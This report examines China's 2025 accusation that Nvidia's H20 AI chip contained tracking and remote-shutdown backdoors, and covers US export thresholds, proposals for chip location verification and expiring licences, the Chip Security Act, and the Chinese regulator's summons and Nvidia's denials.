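# China's 2025 accusations of tracking and backdoor features in Nvidia's H20 chips

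## The H20 chip, the Chinese regulator and the terms of the dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data-security regulator, summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor.

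For almost three years before China's accusations, the dispute over Nvidia's chips was mostly about the US government trying to keep them out of China while Chinese companies tried to get them. The H20 came out of that earlier dispute.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and running the model means repeatedly multiplying and adding them. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel, with fast memory stacked beside them to hold the parameters. Data-centre operators typically put eight of these chips in a server, fill racks with servers and wire the racks into a cluster, so that thousands of chips can share one job.

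That job is either training, in which developers adjust the model's parameters until it performs well, or inference, in which the finished model answers requests. Processing power usually limits training, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its own memory, usually limits inference, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. American export rules measured processing power but for a long time ignored memory bandwidth.

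### How the export rules produced the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. Its rule applied to chips that combined high computing power with high interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data with one another. Nvidia responded by slowing the interconnect on its two best chips, the A100 and the H100, and legally selling the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. Nvidia did not change the arithmetic units, and BIS came to believe that the modified chips could train AI models nearly as well as the originals.

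On 17 October 2023 BIS therefore rewrote the test, dropping interconnect speed and introducing two new measures. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, total processing performance is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Performance density is that figure divided by the processor's area in square millimetres, and serves as a proxy for how advanced the chip is. A data-centre chip needed a full export licence if its total processing performance was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Below that, a lighter licensing tier began at a performance score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

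The H20 escaped both tiers because it falls just below those thresholds. It performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 148 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying either rate, in trillions, by the bit length gives 2,368, which is 32 points short of 2,400. Its density is 2.9, just short of 3.2. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) published the design in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* within a month of the new rule and described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

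The H100 is 6.68 times as fast as the H20, according to Nvidia specifications reported in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). The table compares the H20 with the standard server version of the H100.

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | about 1,980 trillion |
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | about 15,800 |
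| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB per second | 3.35 TB per second |
| Interconnect speed | 900 GB per second | 900 GB per second |

The lower half of the table covers what the 2023 rule did not measure, and there the H20 equals or beats the H100.

### Why Chinese companies wanted it

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read more or less the whole model from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read it in 17.5 milliseconds at 4.0 terabytes per second, while the H100 needs about 21 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. The H100's arithmetic units are idle for much of that time, however fast they are.

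By this calculation, the H20 should be about a fifth faster than the H100, which matches the commonly cited figure. Patel and colleagues put the H20's advantage in language-model inference at over 20 per cent. IFP repeated the number in an April 2025 paper urging Washington to stop the sales, and cited them for it, so both figures come from a single estimate made before mass production. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* adds that the chip's delay between tokens is 25 per cent lower "at low batch sizes", meaning when it serves only a few requests at once. When a chip serves many requests, it can read the model once and use it for all of them, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again and the H100 regains its advantage. The H20 was a good chip for some inference workloads but poor value for training.

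Inference was also becoming more important. Newer "reasoning" models use far more computation on each answer than earlier models, and developers had begun to use inference to generate training data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheap and capable models in early 2025, Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba sharply raised their H20 orders to run them. Chinese chips were a weak substitute. IFP cited reports that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, had about 60 per cent of the H100's inference performance, and it doubted that Huawei could make enough 910Cs. Chinese developers had also written much of their code for Nvidia's software tools.

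### Sales up to August 2025

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia sold around one million H20s in 2024. In the first months of 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered at least another $16 billion worth. IFP calculated that this was about 1.3 million chips, at about $12,000 each.

The chip's specifications raised no legal difficulty, but orders on that scale did, because a separate American rule forbade exports for use in a Chinese "supercomputer". BIS defined this as a system capable of 200 petaflops (200 thousand trillion operations per second) on 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s reach that speed. IFP calculated that, to stay legal, the three buyers would have had to spread their chips over nearly 500 separate clusters, which no company would do by choice. IFP inferred this problem from the size of the orders, and had only suggestive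 evidence that Tencent had already built a cluster that met the definition.

According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a disclosure to investors, the US government told the company on 9 April that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, because of the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer there. Five days later, officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. It also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The US export thresholds set in 2023 had not covered these features.

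Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments that it could no longer use. It eventually booked $4.5 billion in the quarter to 27 April (Nvidia, 2025). In that quarter it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue the following quarter.

The ban lasted three months. In mid-July Nvidia said it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the US government had assured it that licences would be granted. The Trump administration presented the reversal as part of negotiations over rare-earth magnets, whose export Beijing had restricted. Members of Congress from both parties objected. Late that month Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Nvidia had placed a new order for 300,000 H20 chips with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures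 its chips (*Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand*, carried by The Standard in Hong Kong). The order would add to a stockpile of 600,000 to 700,000. Nvidia and TSMC declined to comment, and the Commerce Department had not yet approved any licences.

In August the administration announced a further condition. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received 15 per cent of the proceeds. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, finance chief Colette Kress said that officials had expressed an expectation of receiving the 15 per cent, but that the government had published no regulation to that effect. Some Chinese customers had received licences in the preceding weeks, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them.

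When the CAC made its accusation, Chinese companies already owned very large numbers of H20s, and the next batch had not shipped.

### The Cyberspace Administration of China

The CAC began in 2011 as the State Internet Information Office. It censors online content, regulates internet companies and oversees data security. Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media, describes it as the executive arm of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department.

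A summons (*yuetan*) is a formal interview in which a company must explain itself, and Chinese law does not ordinarily treat it as a penalty. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) sets out the laws that the CAC invoked and puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or roughly $70,000. That would be negligible for Nvidia, which had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in less than a quarter. Chen (2025) points out in *For Nvidia* that many summonses lead to no further action, as with Walmart earlier that year.

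Companies fear a cybersecurity review. The CAC's review office can open one, with prior approval from Xi's commission, when a member body of the review system, such as the Ministry of State Security, believes a product may affect national security. In July 2021 the CAC began reviewing the ride-hailing company DiDi two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange, and it barred the company from registering new users during the review. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) treats that case as the first of its kind.

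A closer precedent for Nvidia is Micron, an American maker of memory chips. The CAC opened a review of Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed it on 21 May. Operators of "critical information infrastructure", chiefly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, had to stop buying Micron's products, and private companies not bound by the order became wary too. In July 2025 the CAC had not opened a review of Nvidia, and its officials had not publicly used the phrase "critical information infrastructure" about Nvidia.

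### Backdoors, kill switches and location checks

Several technical terms run through the dispute, and the people who used them did not always keep them apart.

*Firmware* is the software stored on a device that starts it and controls its basic functions. The manufacturer can usually update it, so a chip's behaviour may change after the sale even though the silicon stays the same. An *attestation* is a statement of a chip's identity and the firmware it is running, signed by the chip with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. The signature lets someone verify both remotely.

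*Location verification* means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. The method IFP favours needs no satellite receiver or new hardware. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives over fibre after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can't seem closer unless someone has copied its key. Several servers in different places can together establish which country the chip is in, but they are very unlikely to identify the building. If the owner disconnects the chip from the internet, the check can't locate it, though investigators may find the lack of a reply suspicious.

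*Remote disabling*, or a "kill switch", is the ability of someone other than the operator to shut down a chip from a distance. A location check produces information but leaves the chip running, and a chip can support such checks without having a kill switch. A *hardware-enabled mechanism* is any function, built into a chip or tied to it, that helps enforce or verify a rule about where or how the chip is used.

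A *backdoor* is a hidden way to get past a device's normal access controls. China's Ministry of State Security used the word in much this sense ten days before the summons, when it warned that foreign manufacturers might deliberately embed backdoors in chips and control the devices with special signals. Because a backdoor must be hidden, a function that the manual describes does not count as one, even if it is unwelcome.

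Cars are a fair comparison. A driver can subscribe to a service that finds the car if someone steals it, and can cancel later. A lender may finance the car only if it has a tracker and an immobiliser, which the contract describes and the driver may not remove. Or somebody may hide a tracker behind the bumper.

AI chips allow the same three arrangements. The first is a disclosed function that the owner can refuse, such as monitoring software that a data-centre operator may install or leave out. The second is a disclosed function that the owner cannot refuse. The Chip Security Act, a bill then before the US Congress, would have created one by requiring location checks on export-controlled chips. The third is a hidden function, and only this one is a backdoor.

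The CAC's case went from American lawmakers' calls for compulsory tracking, to experts' opinion that the technology was mature, to backdoors in a chip already on sale. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) shortened the reasoning further, reporting the CAC's position that the H20 had a backdoor vulnerability because of its built-in tracking and shutdown technology. The inference is weak, because neither a bill that has not passed nor a company's ability to build such a function shows that the chip contains it.

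Still, a Chinese buyer has reason to dislike the second arrangement, a compulsory function, almost as much as the third, a hidden one, since either could let a foreign government interfere with equipment the buyer has paid for. The two differ mainly in how they can be discovered. A compulsory function is documented in a statute, a sales contract or a manual. Finding a hidden one requires examining the chip and its firmware, and even an examination that finds nothing cannot prove the function is absent. The first arrangement can also become the second without any change to the chip, because a new law or contract clause can make an optional function compulsory.

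## American proposals to locate and disable exported chips, 2024 to July 2025

The American proposals that the CAC cited against Nvidia began partly as a way to loosen export controls. In the October 2023 rule whose thresholds shaped the H20, BIS also invited ideas for "hardware-based technical solutions" that would limit the training of large AI models. It said it could exempt chips with such features from the controls, which might let chipmakers sell them in more countries.

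The other motive was smuggling. BIS had no reliable way of knowing where a chip was after export. In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, published by AI Frontiers, cited a CNAS estimate that smugglers had brought about 100,000 controlled chips into China in a single year, with a range from tens of thousands to one million.

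### The research proposals of 2024

In the first half of 2024, three research organisations published the proposals that most of the later debate drew on. The proposals differed on whether anyone should be able to stop a chip from working.

CNAS made the most far-reaching proposal. Its report *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, published on 8 January 2024, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. The report estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the module. Many of the parts already existed on commercial chips, but not in a form that could resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

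Remote disabling was therefore part of the CNAS design. The CNAS paper rejected secret monitoring and "back doors", and a licensing module that the manufacturer documents is not a backdoor. Still, two of the paper's suggestions would worry a Chinese buyer. The first was that the Commerce Department might reward chipmakers by relaxing its policy on exports to lower-risk customers in China, so the proposal envisaged some of these chips going there. The second was that the government could make the features compulsory first and decide later what to do with them, since "they need not be used immediately".

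Ten days later Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), which discussed two mechanisms. "Offline licensing", much like the CNAS operating licence, stops or slows a chip whose licence has run out. A "fixed set" leaves every chip running but limits how many can exchange data at high speed. In one version, each chip holds a list of approved partners and blocks fast connections to any other chip. A buyer could still use such chips to answer requests from customers, but could not wire thousands of them together to train a large model.

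The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another Washington think tank, made the most modest proposal. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published on 6 May 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne recommended a software-only check of roughly where a chip is. They thought it would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The check could not disable a chip. Brass and Aarne listed remote lock-down among the steps a regulator might take after a failed check, and compared it to the region locks on printer cartridges, but left its design to others.

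These proposals came from a small group of people. Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS and the IAPS reports, and IAPS thanked Fist, Kulp and another of the RAND authors, Lennart Heim, for their comments. Several American experts later agreed that the technology was feasible, but some of them had already said so in their own earlier work.

### How delay-based location verification works

A location check measures how long a chip takes to sign and return a challenge from a server. The challenge is usually a fresh random number, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The server uses its own clock, so the check does not rely on the chip's clock.

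If the whole exchange takes *t* milliseconds, the signal had at most *t*/2 milliseconds to reach the chip and the same again to return. At 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre,

maximum distance = 200 × *t*/2 = 100*t* kilometres.

Suppose a company in Singapore has bought controlled chips, and the verifier has a server there. If a chip's reply takes 4 milliseconds to arrive, the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. It is therefore not in Shenzhen, a centre of the Chinese electronics trade about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. But the check cannot confirm that the chip is in Singapore rather than Kuala Lumpur, which is only about 300 kilometres away.

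If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, a range that includes both Shenzhen and Singapore itself. The chip could have gone to China, or it could still be in Singapore on a slow network. A fast reply can therefore show that a chip is not in China, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is there.

IAPS gave a similar example using real network measurements. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka, one way, which gave a maximum distance of 933 kilometres and made China an implausible location. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gave a maximum of 4,848 kilometres, several times the true distance, and left China as one of many possible locations.

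Long delays are common even when everyone is honest, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest path. IAPS found that a message from Moscow to New York might travel 11,050 kilometres via Stockholm and Munich instead of 7,500 kilometres directly. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. A verifier therefore needs servers near where the chips are supposed to be.

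Estimates of how accurately a chip can be located vary widely. IAPS gave a range of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres for delay-based methods, depending on the algorithm and the placement of servers. Fist, who by 2025 was at IFP, told Reuters that the method would locate a chip to a country. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who wanted to make such checks compulsory, described a much more precise version in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025). He proposed putting a trusted device inside the data centre and requiring each chip to reply to it within 10 microseconds. Light travels three kilometres in that time, so the chip must be within 1.5 kilometres of the device, or just under a mile. Foster's version needs a trusted device in every data centre and an owner who agrees to connect it, while the country-level version needs only servers elsewhere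 on the internet and chips that reply to them.

Satellite positioning is more precise than either, locating a chip to within about 3 to 100 metres. IAPS advised against relying on it because the signal may not reach inside a data centre and is easy to fake.

Cost was not a major obstacle to verifying chip locations. In 2024 IAPS thought a few dozen servers would cover the world. It later estimated 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year is far more than the first estimate implied, but tiny compared with Nvidia's chip sales.

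A better objection is that the checks may not be secure. IAPS conceded that motivated and sophisticated adversaries could probably get around them, and compared the checks to a spam filter, which is useful although some spam gets through. The checks also depend on the chip's key staying secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warned that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They suggested identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead, and in small tests their method recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100 per cent accuracy. Location checks are therefore most likely to work against resellers and shell companies that fear discovery, and are much less effective against a government willing to spend heavily that does not mind if Washington finds out.

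### Licences that expire

Somebody has to act on the result of a location check. The researchers' main proposal for making the chip itself enforce the rules was to use licences that expire.

Under offline licensing, a manufacturer or regulator issues a signed licence for a particular chip, valid until a certain date or for a certain amount of computation. When the chip starts, its security hardware checks the signature and a timer or counter that the owner is not supposed to be able to alter. If the licence has run out, the chip does not start, or runs much more slowly, until the owner obtains a new one. The licensing is "offline" because the chip needs no contact with the issuer between renewals. Foster suggested renewing every six months.

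Offline licensing amounts to remote disabling with a delay. In its December 2024 paper, CNAS denied that offline licensing implied "an at-will remote shutdown capability" and said that its authors did not advocate one. The denial is accurate in that nobody can send a command to stop the chip immediately, and the owner knows the expiry date in advance. But the issuer can decline to renew the licence, and when it expires the chip stops and the operator has no legitimate way to restart it. With a six-month licence, a chip would run for at most six months after the issuer decided to cut it off, and for three months on average if the decision came at a random moment.

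A licence gives the issuer more power than an off switch in one respect, because a licensed chip stops working if no renewal arrives, without the command that an off switch requires. A war, new sanctions or the issuer's bankruptcy could therefore shut down chips without anyone deciding to do so.

James Petrie, an AI hardware security researcher who supports offline licensing, wrote in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) that it works by "disabling AI chips unless they have an up-to-date license". Petrie thought a firmware update might add a minimal version to existing chips within a year, if they had certain common security features. A follow-up paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), calls the firmware design an "off-switch" and proposes a stronger one, with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip,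 each checking for permission to run.

Researchers considered who should hold this power. CNAS suggested that issuing a licence could require several governments and companies to agree. Foster proposed dividing the signing key among six countries that control parts of the chip supply chain, any four of which could issue a licence. He argued that the rest of the free world would not accept Donald Trump alone deciding who could run their chips. This arrangement might reassure a European buyer but would not reassure a Chinese one, since Foster wanted the "trusted democracies" to hold the keys and named China first among the countries he wanted to keep the technology from.

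*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes location verification and licensing as separate mechanisms, and location verification does not require licensing. The two are easy to combine, however, because an issuer could make renewal of a chip's license depend on a recent location check. CNAS recommended this combination for countries with a high risk of smuggling. A reader of these papers could reasonably see a compulsory location check as the first part of a system that would also be able to turn chips off.

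### Foster's statement about Nvidia's chips

In 2024, the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill that directed the Commerce Department to report on the feasibility of on-chip export enforcement. Foster, who had worked as a particle physicist and designed several chips before entering politics, wanted to require such enforcement. He set out his plan in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (5 May 2025).

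Under Foster's plan, the Commerce Department would write rules for tracking chips after export and for preventing them from starting up if they were not properly licensed. He said the tracking technology was readily available and much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Reuters reported that the independent technical experts it had interviewed agreed, but it did not name them or say how many there were. It also cited two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations, who said the company already tracked the location of AI chips in its own data centres for security. Nvidia, which had said publicly that it could not track its products after sale, declined to comment.

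Foster's statement that much of the technology was "already built in" referred to the components of a location check, and it is not evidence that Nvidia was tracking anyone. A location check needs a chip that has its own secret key and can sign a challenge, and Nvidia had built both features into its leading data-centre chips to protect customers' data. IAPS had made the same observation about the H100 a year earlier. A working system also needs software on the chip to answer the challenges, a network of servers to send them, and somebody to keep the records. A general statement about Nvidia's products also cannot establish what the H20 itself contained.

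The experts' support for disabling chips was weaker still. Reuters reported that preventing unlicensed chips from starting would be technically harder than checking their location, and Foster said only that the time had come to begin discussing it. Later that month he pointed out that Nvidia's modules contained a trusted timer of the kind a licence needs. But he also found the company's public documents ambiguous about whether a chip could start without passing its security checks, which would make a licence largely ineffective.

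At the end of July, the CAC cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. The experts Reuters consulted in May supported only the claim about tracking, though the CAC may have been referring to others.

### The Chip Security Act as introduced

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the Senate as S. 1705 on 8 May. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, on 15 May, so sources give two dates for the bill. Foster was a co-lead on the House bill, and Reuters, in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), counted eight sponsors from both parties. Foster said that he and Cotton agreed on "approximately nothing" else, and that support for the tracking requirement had been easy to win.

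The Senate bill set the following timetable.

| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| 180 days after enactment | Commerce must require location verification on covered chips before export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country |
| 180 days after enactment | Commerce must require licence holders to report diversion and tampering |
| 1 year after enactment | Commerce, with the Defense Department, must assess further mechanisms and report to Congress |
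| 2 years after that assessment | Commerce must require any further mechanisms it has found appropriate |
| 2 years after enactment, then yearly for three years | Commerce, with the Defense Department, must assess new mechanisms and recommend changes to export controls |

The bill left the method of location verification open. The techniques could be in software, firmware or hardware, but had to be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. The bill required export licence holders to report any credible information they obtained that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. It also allowed the Commerce Department to keep a register of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad.

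The bill covered products in a few classifications on the US export control list, chiefly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, along with any successor or "substantially similar" classifications. The H20 fell just short of the 3A090 thresholds. The licence requirement of April 2025 came from a direct instruction to Nvidia and did not change those thresholds. Read literally, the bill as introduced therefore did not cover the H20 unless the Commerce Department put the chip into a new classification. A location check on the H20 would also have served little purpose, because American officials wanted location verification to show that a chip was not in China, and Nvidia had made the H20 for sale there.

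The bill also did not require a kill switch. On 5 May, Foster had described to Reuters a rule to prevent unlicensed chips from starting, but the bill's mandatory provisions did not include it. He said the bill contained "a study but not a mandate" for time-limited licences.

The study, however, had to examine "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, a phrase that could cover anything from slowing a chip down to stopping it. In deciding what to add, the Commerce Secretary could consider any national security or foreign policy objective he thought appropriate. If he judged a mechanism suitable, the bill obliged him to require it, with no further vote in Congress. A manufacturer cannot know in advance which of its chips will be smuggled, so it would have to build the mechanism into all of them. The bill therefore required tracking and allowed the Secretary to require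 a disabling mechanism within about three years.

The bill included some protections for buyers. The study had to consider whether each mechanism would slow the chips or introduce new security vulnerabilities, and the Secretary had to "prioritize confidentiality" when writing the later requirements. The bill also kept the exchange that BIS had suggested in 2023, since the yearly reports were to recommend looser export rules for chips with approved mechanisms. The policy proposal *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, on rebuilding.tech, included a similar exchange for countries with a smuggling problem. Buyers there could obtain additional chips only if those chips had a "High Security" certification.

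Cotton's office said in *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025) that the longer timetable for further mechanisms allowed for the years companies need to develop a new generation of chips. The chip industry thought the first deadline was also unrealistic. In July two trade groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, joined other industry bodies in writing to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a full technical review before any legislation. Critics pointed out that major changes to a chip's architecture take two or three years. Petrie replied, in effect, that no such change was necessary, because Nvidia's own documentation showed that the key was already in the processor. IAPS thought implementation might take as little as six months.

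Petrie and IAPS have the stronger argument here if the requirement is a country-level check in firmware, which is all that the bill's first stage demanded. The critics' commercial argument is harder to answer. They warned that foreign governments might distrust any American chip with a compulsory tracking function, whatever the function could do, and turn to suppliers such as Huawei. In a concession on timing, a House draft of 15 July, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the first deadline to a year. The *Chip Security Act* page of the bill tracker wtfvote.us lists a 42–0 committee vote for an amended version in March 2026.

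### The White House AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, eight days before the CAC summoned Nvidia, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of policies for federal agencies to pursue. In a passage quoted by Transformer, the administration told officials to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced AI chips to make sure that the chips were not in "countries of concern".

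The passage was mild as policy. It called for officials to explore an option, set no deadline, and did not mention disabling chips. But it gave White House backing to an idea that until then had come mainly from members of Congress and think tanks. It also referred to *existing* features, which an American engineer would probably take to mean the keys and signing functions Foster had talked about in May, but which a Chinese official could take as US government confirmation that some advanced American chips could already report their location.

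## The summons, the state-media campaign and Nvidia's denials, July and August 2025

On 21 July 2025, China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, brought up foreign chips in an article on the messaging app WeChat titled "Beware of Invisible Espionage Channels Around You". The article appeared about a week after Nvidia said it hoped to resume H20 sales and two days before the White House published its plan. Chinascope's *China's Security Ministry Warns of Foreign-Made Tech 'Backdoors'* (2025) summarises the article from a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency.

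The ministry said a manufacturer could build in a backdoor during design or production, then use a special signal to switch on a camera or microphone, or to collect data. It also warned that hackers could exploit the remote maintenance functions that manufacturers install for after-sales service, and that attackers could plant a backdoor through updates without the user noticing. The first warning implies bad faith by the manufacturer, but the other two are ordinary security advice and apply equally to Chinese products. The H20, a data-centre chip, has no camera or microphone, but its maker can update its firmware, so the warning about updates is the most relevant to it.

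The ministry advised organisations that handle classified information to use "autonomous and controllable" Chinese chips and operating systems. According to Geopolitechs, it also recommended routine precautions such as installing patches, checking device logs and watching for abnormal network traffic. The ministry does not name a company in either summary, and its complaint covered smart devices and software as well as chips. The article's timing suggests it may have been the start of a campaign against Nvidia, but this is a guess.

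### The CAC's statement of 31 July

The CAC published its own statement ten days later, on 31 July. Geopolitechs' translation is four sentences long, and only the last mentions the H20.

The CAC began by saying that Nvidia's chips "have been exposed for having serious security issues". It did not say what the issues were or who had exposed them. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) that the chips "have been alleged" to pose serious risks. The difference in wording may just be a matter of translation, but only "exposed" implies that the flaws exist.

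The CAC also said that US lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to include "tracking and location" features. This was accurate, although read literally, the Chip Security Act as introduced did not cover the H20.

The CAC then said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. It did not say that Nvidia had put either technology into the H20.

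The CAC said it had summoned Nvidia under three laws, to protect Chinese users' cybersecurity and data security. It told the company to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20s sold to China and to submit supporting materials. The request covered both vulnerabilities, which are usually accidental, and backdoors, which are deliberate, and it presupposed that the risks existed. The CAC published no test results and did not say which documents it wanted or by when, though its officials may have told Nvidia more at the meeting.

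The experts were probably people Reuters had interviewed for its 5 May article on Foster's plan to track chips, though no source confirms this. Fist was the only independent expert Reuters named. The article also quoted John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, as saying that location-tracking technology "already exists", which is close to the CAC's wording. Moolenaar is a politician, however, and Reuters noted that the technology was not yet in broad use.

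The claim about remote shutdown is harder to trace, because even the American researchers who favoured operating licences for chips thought companies still had to develop the mechanism. The word "revealed" also suggests that insiders gave away a secret, but the Americans known to have discussed these ideas were mostly outsiders arguing publicly for new rules.

### Nvidia's first denial

Nvidia replied the same evening, in slightly different words to different newspapers. Tang quotes the English version, in which a spokesperson said that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". The spokesperson told the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily by email that the chips had no backdoors, "nor do they provide any means for remote access or control by anyone", in Geopolitechs' translation.

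In English, Nvidia denied having hidden ways into its chips. The Chinese wording is broader and, taken literally, would also rule out a remote function that Nvidia had openly documented. The difference may again come from translation, and nothing suggests that Nvidia meant to tell the two audiences different things.

Neither version of Nvidia's denial mentioned location, although the CAC had complained about tracking as well as remote shutdown. A location check does not by itself give anyone access to the customer's data or control over the chip, so the denial addressed the charge of remote shutdown better than the charge of tracking. It covered all of Nvidia's chips and gave no details about the H20.

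Even the Chinese experts who defended the summons treated the backdoor as unproven. The state-run newspaper China Daily reported their views in *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (Ma, 2025). Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, said that summoning a company over security concerns was normal international practice. He said that Nvidia would have ruined itself if its chips really had backdoors, because customers everywhere might abandon them. Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecoms industry association, said that a chip could technically be given tracking functions, and that Nvidia's business would collapse if it had done so.

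Pan and Xiang meant this as a warning, but it is also a reason to doubt the charge. Nvidia sold chips worldwide and had a great deal to lose if anyone found a backdoor in one, so it is unlikely to have added one voluntarily. This reasoning is little help in predicting what Nvidia might do if American law required a backdoor.

Ma also cited a July 2023 case in which the Wuhan authorities said a foreign organisation had attacked the city's earthquake monitoring centre and planted backdoor programs in its data-collection equipment. The case helps explain why Chinese officials worried about backdoors in important infrastructure, but it is not evidence that manufacturers plant them, because the authorities blamed outside attackers.

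### The three laws and the available penalties

The CAC named the three laws but not the articles it relied on. Geopolitechs identified the relevant provisions, each of which allows a regulator to summon someone after it discovers a significant risk.

| Law | What the regulator must discover | Whom it may summon |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, article 56 | Significant security risks in a network, or a security incident | The legal representative or head of the network operator |
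| Data Security Law, article 44 | Significant security risks in data processing | The organisations or individuals concerned |
| Personal Information Protection Law, article 64 | Significant risks in the processing of personal information, or a security incident involving it | The legal representative or head of the organisation processing the information |

The regulator can also require the company to correct the problem. Under article 64 it can instead tell the company to hire a professional firm to audit how it handles personal information.

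The CAC's use of these powers implied that it had already found a significant risk, although its public statement cited only American proposals and opinions. The articles also fit a chipmaker awkwardly, because Nvidia supplies the hardware, while Alibaba or Tencent runs the network in which an H20 works and processes the data on it. Article 44 fits best because it covers any organisation "relevant" to the risk. Article 64 fits worst, since a chip's location in a data centre is not personal information, though a backdoor that let someone read the data on the chip could expose a lot of it.

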